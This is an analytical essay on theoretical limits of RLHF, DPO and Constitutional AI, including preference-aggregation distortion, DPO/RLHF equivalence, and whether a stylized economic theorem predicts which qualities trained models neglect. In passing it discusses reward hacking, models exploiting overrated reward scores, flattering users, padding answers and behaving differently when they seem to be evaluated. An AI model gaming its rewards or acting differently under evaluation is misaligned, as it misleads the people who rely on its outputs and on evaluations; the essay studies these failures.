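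The paper's second theorem, however, fails under this reading. It supposes that an oracle flags the hard contexts, so that the learner can collect labels there and follow the majority. According to the theorem, reducing the loss to $\eta$ takes at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

contexts on average. For a loss of 1 percent of $\gamma$, that is about 4,600 contexts, of which 230 are hard. But the majority favours the concise answer in both worlds, so the learner will be wrong in world $-$ however many labels it collects. The oracle shows where the raters are unreliable but not which way they err. One trustworthy verdict on a hard context would settle the matter.

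The proofs fit a different setup, in which labels favour the better answer 60 percent of the time in both worlds. The label probabilities then differ between worlds, and both theorems hold. But the labels are now noisy rather than misleading, and the result is a familiar one about how many noisy votes are needed to tell which option is ahead. Only the "hard" contexts are useful, because Gaikwad makes the labels on easy contexts fair coin tosses. If the same answer were better in both worlds, the labels would differ but $\gamma$ would be zero, so the learner would have nothing to lose.

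Gaikwad applies the lower bound to RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI on the grounds that all three rely on a proxy signal and a finite amount of feedback. The version with identical labels covers any method that learns from those labels alone, but it is close to a truism. If raters are wrong about some prompts and nothing else reveals their errors, no algorithm can correct those errors. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Gaikwad describes synthetic experiments but reports no results from them.

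### What comparisons leave out when users disagree

Feedback can also be insufficient even when every rater reports their preferences honestly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) considers users who disagree about which answers are useful. Each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A temperature $\beta$, unrelated to the drift penalty with the same symbol, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At $\beta = 4.6$, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99 percent of the time.

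The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. (Wang and Huang's distortion index is a different quantity.) Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$F = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

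At $\beta = 4.6$, $F$ is about 2.34, so in the worst case users get less than half the utility they could have had.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons carry no information. A prompt has 100 possible answers, one of which is special. For 19 percent of users, the special answer has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0. For the remaining 81 percent, the special answer has a utility of 0 and the others have a utility of 0.1 each. When users compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the first group almost always chooses the special answer and the second group chooses it 39 percent of the time, so it wins half its comparisons overall. Ordinary answers also tie with one another. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others, but no algorithm can tell which answer is special because every comparison splits evenly.

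Methods that use the same data can still differ in how close they come to this limit. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setup, which treats each prompt separately and lets the model learn any mix of answers.

| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
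|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $F$ | At least $F$ |
| NLHF | $F$ | $F$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Above $F$, at most $F^2$; at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$; no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

NLHF's guarantee has a short proof. Write $U$ for average utility. Although the Bradley–Terry curve is S-shaped, a straight-line expression bounds it from above, so for any two answers $x$ and $y$

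$$P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14 U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

The same inequality holds for mixes of answers. NLHF's mix wins at least half the time against every permitted mix, including the one with the highest average utility. If $x$ is NLHF's mix and $y$ is this best mix, the left side is at least zero, so the best mix has at most $\tfrac14/\ell = F$ times the average utility of NLHF's mix.

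RLHF lacks this protection because it fits one score per answer to all the comparisons together. Gölz and colleagues' counterexample has three answers, A, B and C. It holds with $\beta = 4.6$ if 4 percent of users value B at 1 and the other two at 0, and everyone else values C at 1, A at about 0.22 and B at 0. Suppose that almost all comparisons are of A or B with C. B wins 4.9 percent of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.6 percent, so the reward model scores B slightly above A. Suppose also that the starting model almost never writes C, and the limit on drift prevents training from making C common. RLHF then selects B over A, although A has five times the average utility. NLHF would use direct comparisons between A and B, in which users would choose A 70 percent of the time.

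This failure can occur only when the answers in the comparisons are very different from those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. All these figures are worst cases, and the authors call 2.34 "quite reasonable" as a guarantee. Still, their result is more useful than Wang and Huang's for choosing a training method, because it shows that some methods can be better than others even when they share a limit on the data.

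### The limit depends on the type of data

The lower bound of $F$ holds for "any method" only if each user gives one comparison and the method has no other data. With two or more comparisons per user, Gölz and colleagues prove it only for methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer. RLHF and NLHF qualify, but a method that used patterns in each user's choices might do better. Such patterns may be hard to find in existing data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

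Recording how long each labeler takes to choose can remove the limit without asking anyone a second question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models each labeler as accumulating noisy impressions of two answers until the balance reaches a threshold. Labelers with strong preferences tend to reach it sooner, so a quick choice suggests a large difference in utility. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for every response time so that the weighted choices average to the population's true average preference. Their estimate converges to that average even when each anonymous labeler makes a single choice. A learner can use the average utilities to pick the best answer, which gives a distortion of 1.

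The method matched an estimator that already knew the threshold, both on synthetic data and on an existing dataset of people choosing between rewards at different times. The error of an estimator that used only the choices levelled off above zero. The main proof assumes that all labelers share one threshold. If some people are more hesitant than others, their slowness could be mistaken for indifference. The standard datasets for training language models also don't record response times.

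Labels for the strength of a preference are easier to get. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that many preference datasets already distinguish strong from weak preferences, and that even a few bits of information about utility can reduce distortion in single-winner elections. In the example with 100 answers, such labels would identify the special answer, because only its supporters would report strong preferences.

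Knowing which group each user belongs to can also help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let a model give different answers to different groups. They prove that if group membership is uninformative about preferences, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below $F$, however large the sample. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, their method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

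### How much communication agreement requires

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much information people and AI systems must exchange to reach agreement. The setup has $N$ agents, human and artificial, and $M$ objectives, each of which scores the possible states of a task from 0 to 1. The agents send messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect scores within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other on every objective. Nayebi connects this to RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI by treating preference labels, ratings and safety flags as messages.

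The most general result is that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible protocol needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, ignoring an unspecified constant. The requirement becomes unmanageable only if $M$ or $N$ is enormous, for example if every state of a huge task needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the proof doesn't establish that human values require so many separate objectives. Nor does it establish that real objectives resemble the worst case. Agreement is also not the same as being right, since agents who share a mistake meet the criterion too.

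Nayebi's stronger bounds apply to narrower classes of protocol. One adds a term that grows with the number of states, $D$. It assumes that each message shifts beliefs only gradually and that the agents first use a particular procedure to construct a shared prior (a common set of starting beliefs). Another applies to agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' priors differ by $\nu$, such a protocol may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before the conversation starts. Nayebi constructs a case where $\nu$ is about $e^{-D}$, so 50 states would require roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples.

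Nayebi concludes from these narrower results that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The sampling result shows that agents can fail to cover very rare states, which matters if one of those states is a catastrophe. But its proof does not involve optimizing a proxy reward. For reward hacking to follow, training would also have to lead the model into an uncovered state where the proxy reward was high and the true value low. In the constructed case, the difference between the priors can change the expected score by at most about $10^{-22}$, so the result has little bearing on average performance.

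### What pretraining and a constitution add

Before post-training, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, much of it about what people value. One can object that this writing supplies most of the information assumed to be missing in the bounds. This is a reasonable objection to Nayebi's worst case, which depends on the agents' starting beliefs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, allows that training on human-generated data may bring a model's prior close to people's.

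A closer prior helps with some of the bounds but not others. The bound that grows with the number of states has an extra term $D\nu$, where $D$ is the number of states and $\nu$ is the distance between priors. For a million states, this term falls from 500,000 to 1 if the distance falls from 0.5 to one in a million. The general bound doesn't contain $\nu$, so it doesn't change for the worst-case beliefs. In defense of that bound, pretraining also transmits bits, only earlier, but those bits are easy to get from text. If a pretrained model already represents 1,000 candidate objectives, including the right one, and the feedback can distinguish them, the developer needs only about 10 more bits to select the right one.

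In Gaikwad's setup with identical labels, feedback can't do that, but prior knowledge can still help. Suppose pretraining leads the learner to give world $+$ a probability of 90 percent, and such estimates are right 90 percent of the time. The learner then loses 10 percent of $\gamma$ on average by giving the concise answer, instead of 50. The worst case doesn't improve, because the learner still loses all of $\gamma$ if the world is $-$. Pretraining can similarly weaken Gölz and colleagues' bound in practice. Their proof relies on answers being interchangeable to the learner, but a model that has read about allergies could guess that a warning about peanuts matters enormously to a few users. The guess improves the expected result but doesn't provide a guarantee.

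A written constitution adds information more directly. The learner could infer from the principle "do not prefer an answer because it is longer" that it is in world $+$, which it could not infer from any number of the biased labels. The bound for methods that see only those labels would therefore no longer apply. However, Constitutional AI still needs a model to apply the principle, and that model may have learned from its training data to prefer longer answers. If so, it may favour the padded answer despite the principle.

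Three of the lower bounds therefore hold for any learner restricted to the specified data or communication: the loss of half of $\gamma$ when labels are identical, the distortion of $F$ with one comparison per user, and Nayebi's general bound. RLHF's exponential distortion and Nayebi's bounds for particular protocols are narrower. Outside information can weaken or remove the limits on learning from labels, but it doesn't have the same effect on Wang and Huang's theorem, which concerns a model's behavior rather than what it can learn. A pretrained model may contain the information that users value accuracy and still neglect accuracy because the evaluation rewards something else.

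## Checking whether the methods fit the same model

To apply Wang and Huang's theorem to RLHF, DPO or Constitutional AI, someone first has to write down what each method optimizes. They then have to find four things in each method: the qualities its evaluation covers, the reward weight on each quality, the alignment gap $\lambda$ and a budget of effort.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

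Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the objective that RLHF maximizes. For a single prompt $x$, this objective is the average reward minus the drift penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$$

Both averages are over the answers the model writes. To find the best model, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

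where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\right]$$

Substituting this reward into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy ("policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for a model's probabilities of answers).

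$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the comparisons. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

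A reward model in RLHF minimizes the same loss as DPO, but with its own scores for the two responses. In DPO, the language model is already the optimal policy for the scores it implies, so no reinforcement learning step is needed afterward.

### What the equivalence needs

The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly. Raheja and Pochhi point out that real preferences can form cycles, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, and the data contain equal numbers of each comparison. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so RLHF and DPO both leave the language model unchanged. A wrong preference model can therefore lead both methods to the same wrong result.

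Limited flexibility does separate them. The derivation lets the model take on any set of probabilities, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers and a single adjustable parameter $\theta$. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the model can't make the first answer more likely without making the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

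| Answer | True reward | Start | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Second | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| Third | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |

DPO raises $\theta$ to reproduce the one-point gap between the first and third answers, which makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF has a separate reward model, which can learn all three scores from the same data. Reinforcement learning then lowers $\theta$ and raises the average reward to 2.42. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for DPO at large values of $\beta$, where the changes are smaller but in the same directions. DPO fails in this way even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

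The data also have to cover the answers the model might write. Suppose a starting model gives A, B and C equal probabilities, the data compare only A with B, and A wins 70 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's loss is lowest when A is 7/3 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 percent meet this condition, but so do 7, 3 and 90 percent. The loss doesn't depend on C's probability, so it can't prevent the model from writing C most of the time. In RLHF, the drift penalty applies to every answer the model writes, including C, although the reward model's score for C may be wrong because the data include no comparisons with C.

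Raheja and Pochhi report a general version of this result. Methods that learn from fixed comparisons need data covering the answers of every model training could produce, while reinforcement learning on fresh answers needs data covering only the best model's answers.

Finally, training has to reach the optimum. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often trained models give the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 42 percent of pairs in a standard validation set, or 54 percent after an adjustment for length. Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect optimization would have given at least 86 percent on either measure. Because these were validation pairs, the shortfall may be partly due to poor generalization instead of unfinished training. In either case,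 an equivalence between optimal models is weak evidence about models this far from the optimum.

### How the loss can fall while the model prefers the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides another assumption: that the optimal RLHF model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how this can fail:

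$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the starting model strongly favors the rejected answer, the first term on the right is very negative, and the reward difference may be too small to outweigh it.

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the starting model writes A only 5 percent of the time and B otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal RLHF model writes A 11 percent of the time. The table gives DPO's average loss on two datasets, one recording everyone's choice and one recording only the majority's. In the second, every label favors A.

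| Probability of A | Loss, 70% of labels favor A | Loss, all labels favor A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (start) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 11% (RLHF optimum) | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 50% | 0.935 | 0.051 |
| 99% | 2.262 | 0.0005 |

The loss measures how much more the model favors A than it did at the start. In both datasets, it falls as the probability of A rises from 5 to 11 percent, even though the model still writes the rejected answer 89 percent of the time. A developer who watched only the loss would wrongly think the model had learned to prefer A.

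Yang and colleagues go further, claiming in their main theorem that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the hidden assumption holds for every pair in the data. The "only if" part is wrong, because in the middle column the assumption fails but the loss is lowest at 11 percent, exactly where RLHF ends up. Chen and colleagues prove, without the hidden assumption, that RLHF and DPO share this optimum when the data contain people's true preference rates.

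The mistake comes from using two kinds of data in one proof. For the "if" part, Yang and colleagues use labels that favor each answer as often as people do, but for the "only if" part, they count only labels that favor the preferred answer, as in the right-hand column. With only those labels, DPO's loss keeps falling as A approaches 100 percent, whether or not the hidden assumption holds. A reward model trained on the same labels would have a similar problem, because a larger gap between its two scores would always fit the labels better. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution in the derivation is valid either way and that RLHF also ends up favoring the rejected answer.

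Their warning about the starting model is still useful. They estimate that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, the assumption fails for 45.5 percent of pairs in a common preference dataset. But this figure is hard to interpret. The average reward difference divided by $\beta$ was 0.20, so the average difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the better answer only 50.5 percent of the time, so the reward scores were probably on some other scale. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so a low probability under the starting model doesn't necessarily reflect an answer's content.

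DPO's updates also shrink as the model improves on its starting point. In the example, the factor that scales each update for a label favoring A falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 by the time A reaches 50 percent. A model with a bad starting point may therefore stall even if every label favors A. To test this, Yang and colleagues made the starting model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20 to 40 percent of the data. After DPO, the models won 15 to 17 percent of comparisons on a length-adjusted benchmark. Models trained with a variant that also directly rewards favoring the preferred answer won 24 to 28 percent. These results support the idea that a poor starting model holds DPO back, but the experiment didn't include RLHF, so it can't show that the two methods differ.

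### Fixed comparisons and fresh outputs

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and the answers compared can come from the starting model or from other models. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the starting model writes the answers and people compare them. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, and these may contain answers from other models. Rafailov and colleagues then recommend fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers before DPO, so that the starting model is closer to the data.

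RLHF also trains its reward model on stored comparisons, but its reinforcement learning stage uses answers the model generates during training, so it searches for answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes that kind of answer $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely relative to the others, which raises it from 0.1 percent of the model's output to 96 percent.

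This kind of answer might never appear in a fixed dataset, in which case DPO would have no label favoring it. But DPO can still produce bad answers that nobody compared, like C in the earlier example. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that training on fixed data can lead to a model that chooses answers outside the data and still has a low loss. RLHF and DPO can therefore reach similarly bad behavior for different reasons, RLHF because the proxy reward scores it highly and DPO because nothing in the data rules it out.

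Fresh outputs can make reward hacking worse if a fixed reward model labels them, because the reward model repeats the one-in-1,000 mistake every time. Careful human labelers can catch the mistake as soon as it becomes common.

DPO can also use fresh outputs, so you can't tell from a method's name which data it uses. Calandriello and colleagues study an online version in which the current model writes both answers and a trained preference model picks one. They prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the RLHF optimum is still a stationary point, meaning that a model already there would on average stay there. Fresh data therefore need not change the ideal result, but they do change which mistakes come up during training. Raheja and Pochhi describe other mixtures, including one that alternates between generating new comparisons and running DPO, and one that uses stored comparisons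 for the preferences and fresh outputs for the drift penalty.

### Constitutional AI changes the judge

The derivation doesn't depend on who made the comparisons, so it also holds for the labels that a model supplies in Constitutional AI. A developer could run DPO on those labels. RLHF and DPO are ways of optimizing, while Constitutional AI is mainly a way of getting labels, so a claim that a theorem covers all three isn't a claim about three separate optimizers.

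Human and model labels are likely to contain different errors, however. When many people label answers, their individual mistakes partly cancel out, although shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, don't. If one model labels everything, any bias it has affects the whole dataset. That model may also miss the same problems as the model being trained, especially if both come from the same developer.

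Written principles don't settle how much each quality should count. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict between two values without resolving it, so the system still has to decide which comes first in each case. In the running theorem, the reward weights therefore come from the judge's choices and can't be determined from the constitution. A quality that the constitution mentions but the judge almost never acts on would not be covered in practice.

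A principle can also cover one quality and miss a similar one. Spizzirri gives the example of a system trained to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. A more capable system could give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. A judge that sees only the explanation can reward clarity but can't directly reward faithfulness.

Spizzirri treats RLHF and Constitutional AI as the same kind of method because both optimize toward a fixed description of human values. Spizzirri's argument is philosophical and concerns what any such description will miss as AI systems change the world. It doesn't show that current evaluations leave out particular qualities, or that models neglect those qualities in the way Wang and Huang predict.

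Constitutional AI's supervised stage fits the theorem less well than its reinforcement learning stage because the model imitates revised answers instead of maximizing a reward that favors certain qualities. Someone could still infer weights for those qualities by comparing the revisions with the original answers, but the weights would describe the reviser's habits rather than a reward used in training.

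### Automatically checked answers

When a program checks the answers, the main source of error is the gap between passing the check and doing the task well. Suppose a model writes code and receives a reward of 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. The tests may miss a security flaw, and they don't check whether another programmer could read the code.

By the formula for $\pi^*$, training raises the probabilities of all passing programs by the same factor because they have the same score, so their relative odds stay the same whether or not they are readable. If the starting model picks at random from 100 programs, of which 70 are readable and 20 pass the tests, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model almost always writes passing programs.

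| Readable programs among the 20 that pass | Readable before training | Readable after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 50% |
| 14 | 70% | 70% |
| 18 | 70% | 90% |

The tests ignore readability in all three cases, but readability falls in only one. For any score, weakening the drift penalty makes a quality more common if the model's higher-scoring answers tend to have more of it, and less common if they tend to have less. In Wang and Huang's theorem, by contrast, an uncovered quality always gets too little effort, because the budget is fixed and covered qualities draw effort away from uncovered ones. Whether that conclusion applies to a training method therefore depends heavily on whether a fixed budget is realistic.

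### Finding the theorem's quantities in each method

A limit on tokens or running time can create such a budget. Wang and Huang justify the assumption by noting that all computation is finite, but a finite maximum matters only if the model reaches it. RLHF often makes answers longer, as in the length experiments described earlier, so a model can improve a covered quality by writing more without taking effort away from the others. Some conflicts also have little to do with effort. A model can't both correct a user's mistake and agree with it, but correcting it may take no more tokens. A fixed budget is more plausible for an agent that has to finish a long task before a deadline.

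Wang and Huang suggest testing whether a model uses tokens consistently enough, across different budgets and costs, to look like it is pursuing some objective. Passing this test would show that such an objective exists, but not that it combines the evaluation with the true objective in the way their formula requires.

The alignment gap has an approximate counterpart in RLHF. Splitting the drift penalty into its two logarithms and dividing the objective by $1+\beta$ gives

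$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+\beta}\, r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right] + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta} H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$, the entropy, measures how varied the model's answers are. The evaluation's weight, $1/(1+\beta)$, corresponds to $\lambda$, but the rest goes to the starting model's own preferences and to variety, not to the true objective. For RLHF to match the theorem, the starting model would already have to rank answers by the true objective, and then there would be little reason to train it further. If the starting model neglects accuracy, the trained model may neglect accuracy too, even if $\lambda$ is close to zero.

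$\lambda$ also depends on more than the method. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$, so two developers who both use RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ may have very different values of $\lambda$. Some recipes for training on automatically checked answers have no drift penalty. In this translation, $\lambda$ would then be 1, which the theorem excludes. But training usually stops before the starting model's habits have disappeared, so the length of training would matter more than the formula.

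Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation. This could mean comparing a model before and after training, or comparing how a trained model behaves when it appears to be under evaluation and when it doesn't. These two comparisons could give very different results. A model that has learned to pad all its answers will pad them in both situations, so the second comparison would suggest that $\lambda$ is zero even though the evaluation caused the padding.

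Reward weights are easier to estimate but still take some care. Where gradients aren't available, Wang and Huang suggest changing the input and observing the score. A reward model's input is text, with no separate variable for a quality such as accuracy, so a developer needs pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality. For DPO, the developer could compute the implicit reward from the trained model's probabilities. But those probabilities are also the behavior the theorem is supposed to predict, so the prediction would be partly circular. Training a separate reward model on the same comparisons avoids this.

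The table lists what the theorem needs from each method.

| Method | What is covered | How to measure reward weights | What sets $\lambda$ | Does a fixed budget make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Qualities that affect raters' choices and that the reward model learns | Score pairs of answers that differ in one quality | Drift penalty, scale of the rewards and length of training | Only if a length limit binds; answers often grow during training |
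| DPO | Qualities that separate preferred from rejected answers in the stored data | Train a separate reward model on the same comparisons and test it on such pairs | Drift penalty in theory; in practice also data coverage and how far training gets | Only if a length limit binds; the loss contains no measure of effort |
| Constitutional AI | Qualities the judge acts on when it applies the principles, plus those in human labels for helpfulness | Test both the judge and the preference model on such pairs | As in RLHF for the reinforcement learning stage; unclear for the supervised stage | Often not, since many conflicts between principles cost no extra effort |
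| Automatically checked answers | Whatever the program checks | Change one quality at a time and record how often answers still pass | Mainly length of training if there is no drift penalty | Most plausible for long tasks with a limit on tokens, time or tool use |

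## Deciding how much a stylized economic model supports

RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI fit the running theorem's assumptions only loosely. None of them forces a model to work within a fixed budget of effort, and nothing guarantees that the rest of its behavior will follow the true objective. Wang and Huang answer this kind of objection by saying that their proof only requires a trained model to behave as if it maximized a weighted sum. They cite the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that a theory with unrealistic assumptions is acceptable if its predictions are accurate.

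Economists and philosophers have argued about this defense ever since, because economics relies heavily on stylized models, which keep a few causes and deliberately leave out the rest. Most agree that such models can be useful, but they disagree about what else has to be true before a conclusion about the model supports a claim about the world.

### A car market and a checkerboard

In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) examines this problem using two famous models. In one of them, published in 1970, George Akerlof offered an explanation of why a car loses so much value as soon as it leaves the showroom. Suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and that each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, owners sell only the cars they value at less than $1,000. These are worth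 an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. At any other price, the average car on sale is worth at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars sell. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value each car at $1,000 and buyers would value it at $1,500, so cars would sell.

Thomas Schelling's 1978 model of segregation uses dimes and pennies on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. A coin stays where it is if, for example, at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The board ends up sharply divided, even though the rule allows every coin to stay where it is in the minority. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same pattern.

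Many economists think they learned something about real markets and cities from Akerlof's used-car model and Schelling's checkerboard model, even though people do buy used cars and real cities aren't checkerboards. Akerlof also gave no evidence that the owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do.

Schelling's model shows only that a city would become segregated if it were a grid with two kinds of people who had exactly these preferences, and so on. As Sugden points out, that is a theorem, not an empirical claim. Deduction alone can't establish the more interesting claim that mild preferences produce segregation in real cities. Likewise, Proposition 1 in the running example is a theorem about an imaginary agent, so it can't by itself establish the hypothesis that real AI systems neglect whatever their evaluation omits.

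### Judging a model by its predictions

Friedman compared economic theories to the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum. The formula works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. You therefore have to find out where the formula works, because measuring the air pressure can't tell you whether to use it. Similarly, you can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming the player solves equations, even if the player has never seen them.

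This defense requires a description of where the formula works, which Friedman counted as an essential part of the hypothesis. Wang and Huang list three cases in which their framework doesn't apply: quality has only one dimension, the evaluation covers every dimension, or the agent doesn't respond to the evaluation. Hardly any real language model falls under these exceptions, so the list can't distinguish the language models that the framework describes well from those it doesn't.

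Friedman also argued that we should expect firms to behave as if they were maximizing profit, because those that fall far short tend to go out of business. Similarly, training reinforces behavior that scores well, which is a reason to expect a trained model to behave as if it were maximizing its score. But it isn't a reason to expect the rest of the model's behavior to follow the true objective.

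The theorem doesn't yet have a record of successful predictions either. Wang and Huang say it matches the known tendencies of models to flatter users and write long answers. For flattery, they assume that raters reward user satisfaction too much relative to accuracy, and deduce that the model will put too much effort into satisfaction. The theory can therefore describe a failure researchers had already found. A better test would be to measure the reward weights first and then predict something nobody had yet observed.

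Gibbard and Varian (1978) raise a more basic objection in *Economic Models*. Economists often want to predict what will happen when conditions change, and a model's good record under the old conditions helps little unless the model was accurate for a reason that still holds. A developer who switches from RLHF to another training method faces this problem.

### How accurate the assumptions need to be

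Gibbard and Varian say that someone who uses a model as an approximation claims that its conclusions are close enough to the truth, and that this is because its assumptions are. If the conclusions need to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, there must be some $\delta$ such that the assumptions are accurate to within $\delta$ in this case, and the conclusions are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ wherever the assumptions are that accurate. Each use of a model therefore implies its own standard for how realistic the assumptions must be, and there is no general standard.

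The worked example about thoroughness, clarity and accuracy shows how much this standard can vary. The theorem assumes that the model's internal weight on accuracy is exactly 1. Accuracy would still lose effort if this weight were almost 4, so here the assumption can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. But if the rewards for the three qualities are 1.2, 1 and 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, an internal weight of about 1.12 is enough to stop accuracy from losing effort. The assumption about internal priorities therefore matters most when training distorts the model's priorities only slightly.

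Random errors in the assumptions may also cancel out when many decisions are added together, although Gibbard and Varian warn that they don't always. Systematic errors are more worrying, and a language model's errors about what users want are probably systematic, because it learned from a particular body of text and particular raters.

Other models are caricatures, which exaggerate one feature on purpose. Gibbard and Varian cite Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which education doesn't make workers more productive. Spence didn't believe this, but the assumption isolated another reason to get a degree, which is to show employers that one is capable. Since the inaccuracy is deliberate, the useful test of a caricature is whether a different one leads to the same conclusion.

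Wang and Huang's theorem would be easier to defend as a caricature, because it isolates the effect of evaluating only some qualities. But a caricature supports only a claim about a tendency. It doesn't justify using the distortion index as Wang and Huang want to, to calculate before deployment how severely each quality will suffer.

### Learning from imaginary cases

Sugden thinks that comparing caricatures leaves out the last step, the inference from models to the world. People already make similar inferences between real places. If the housing markets of Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Detroit are segregated, it is reasonable to expect the same in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Schelling's checkerboard is an imaginary city, but it gives us another case to reason from.

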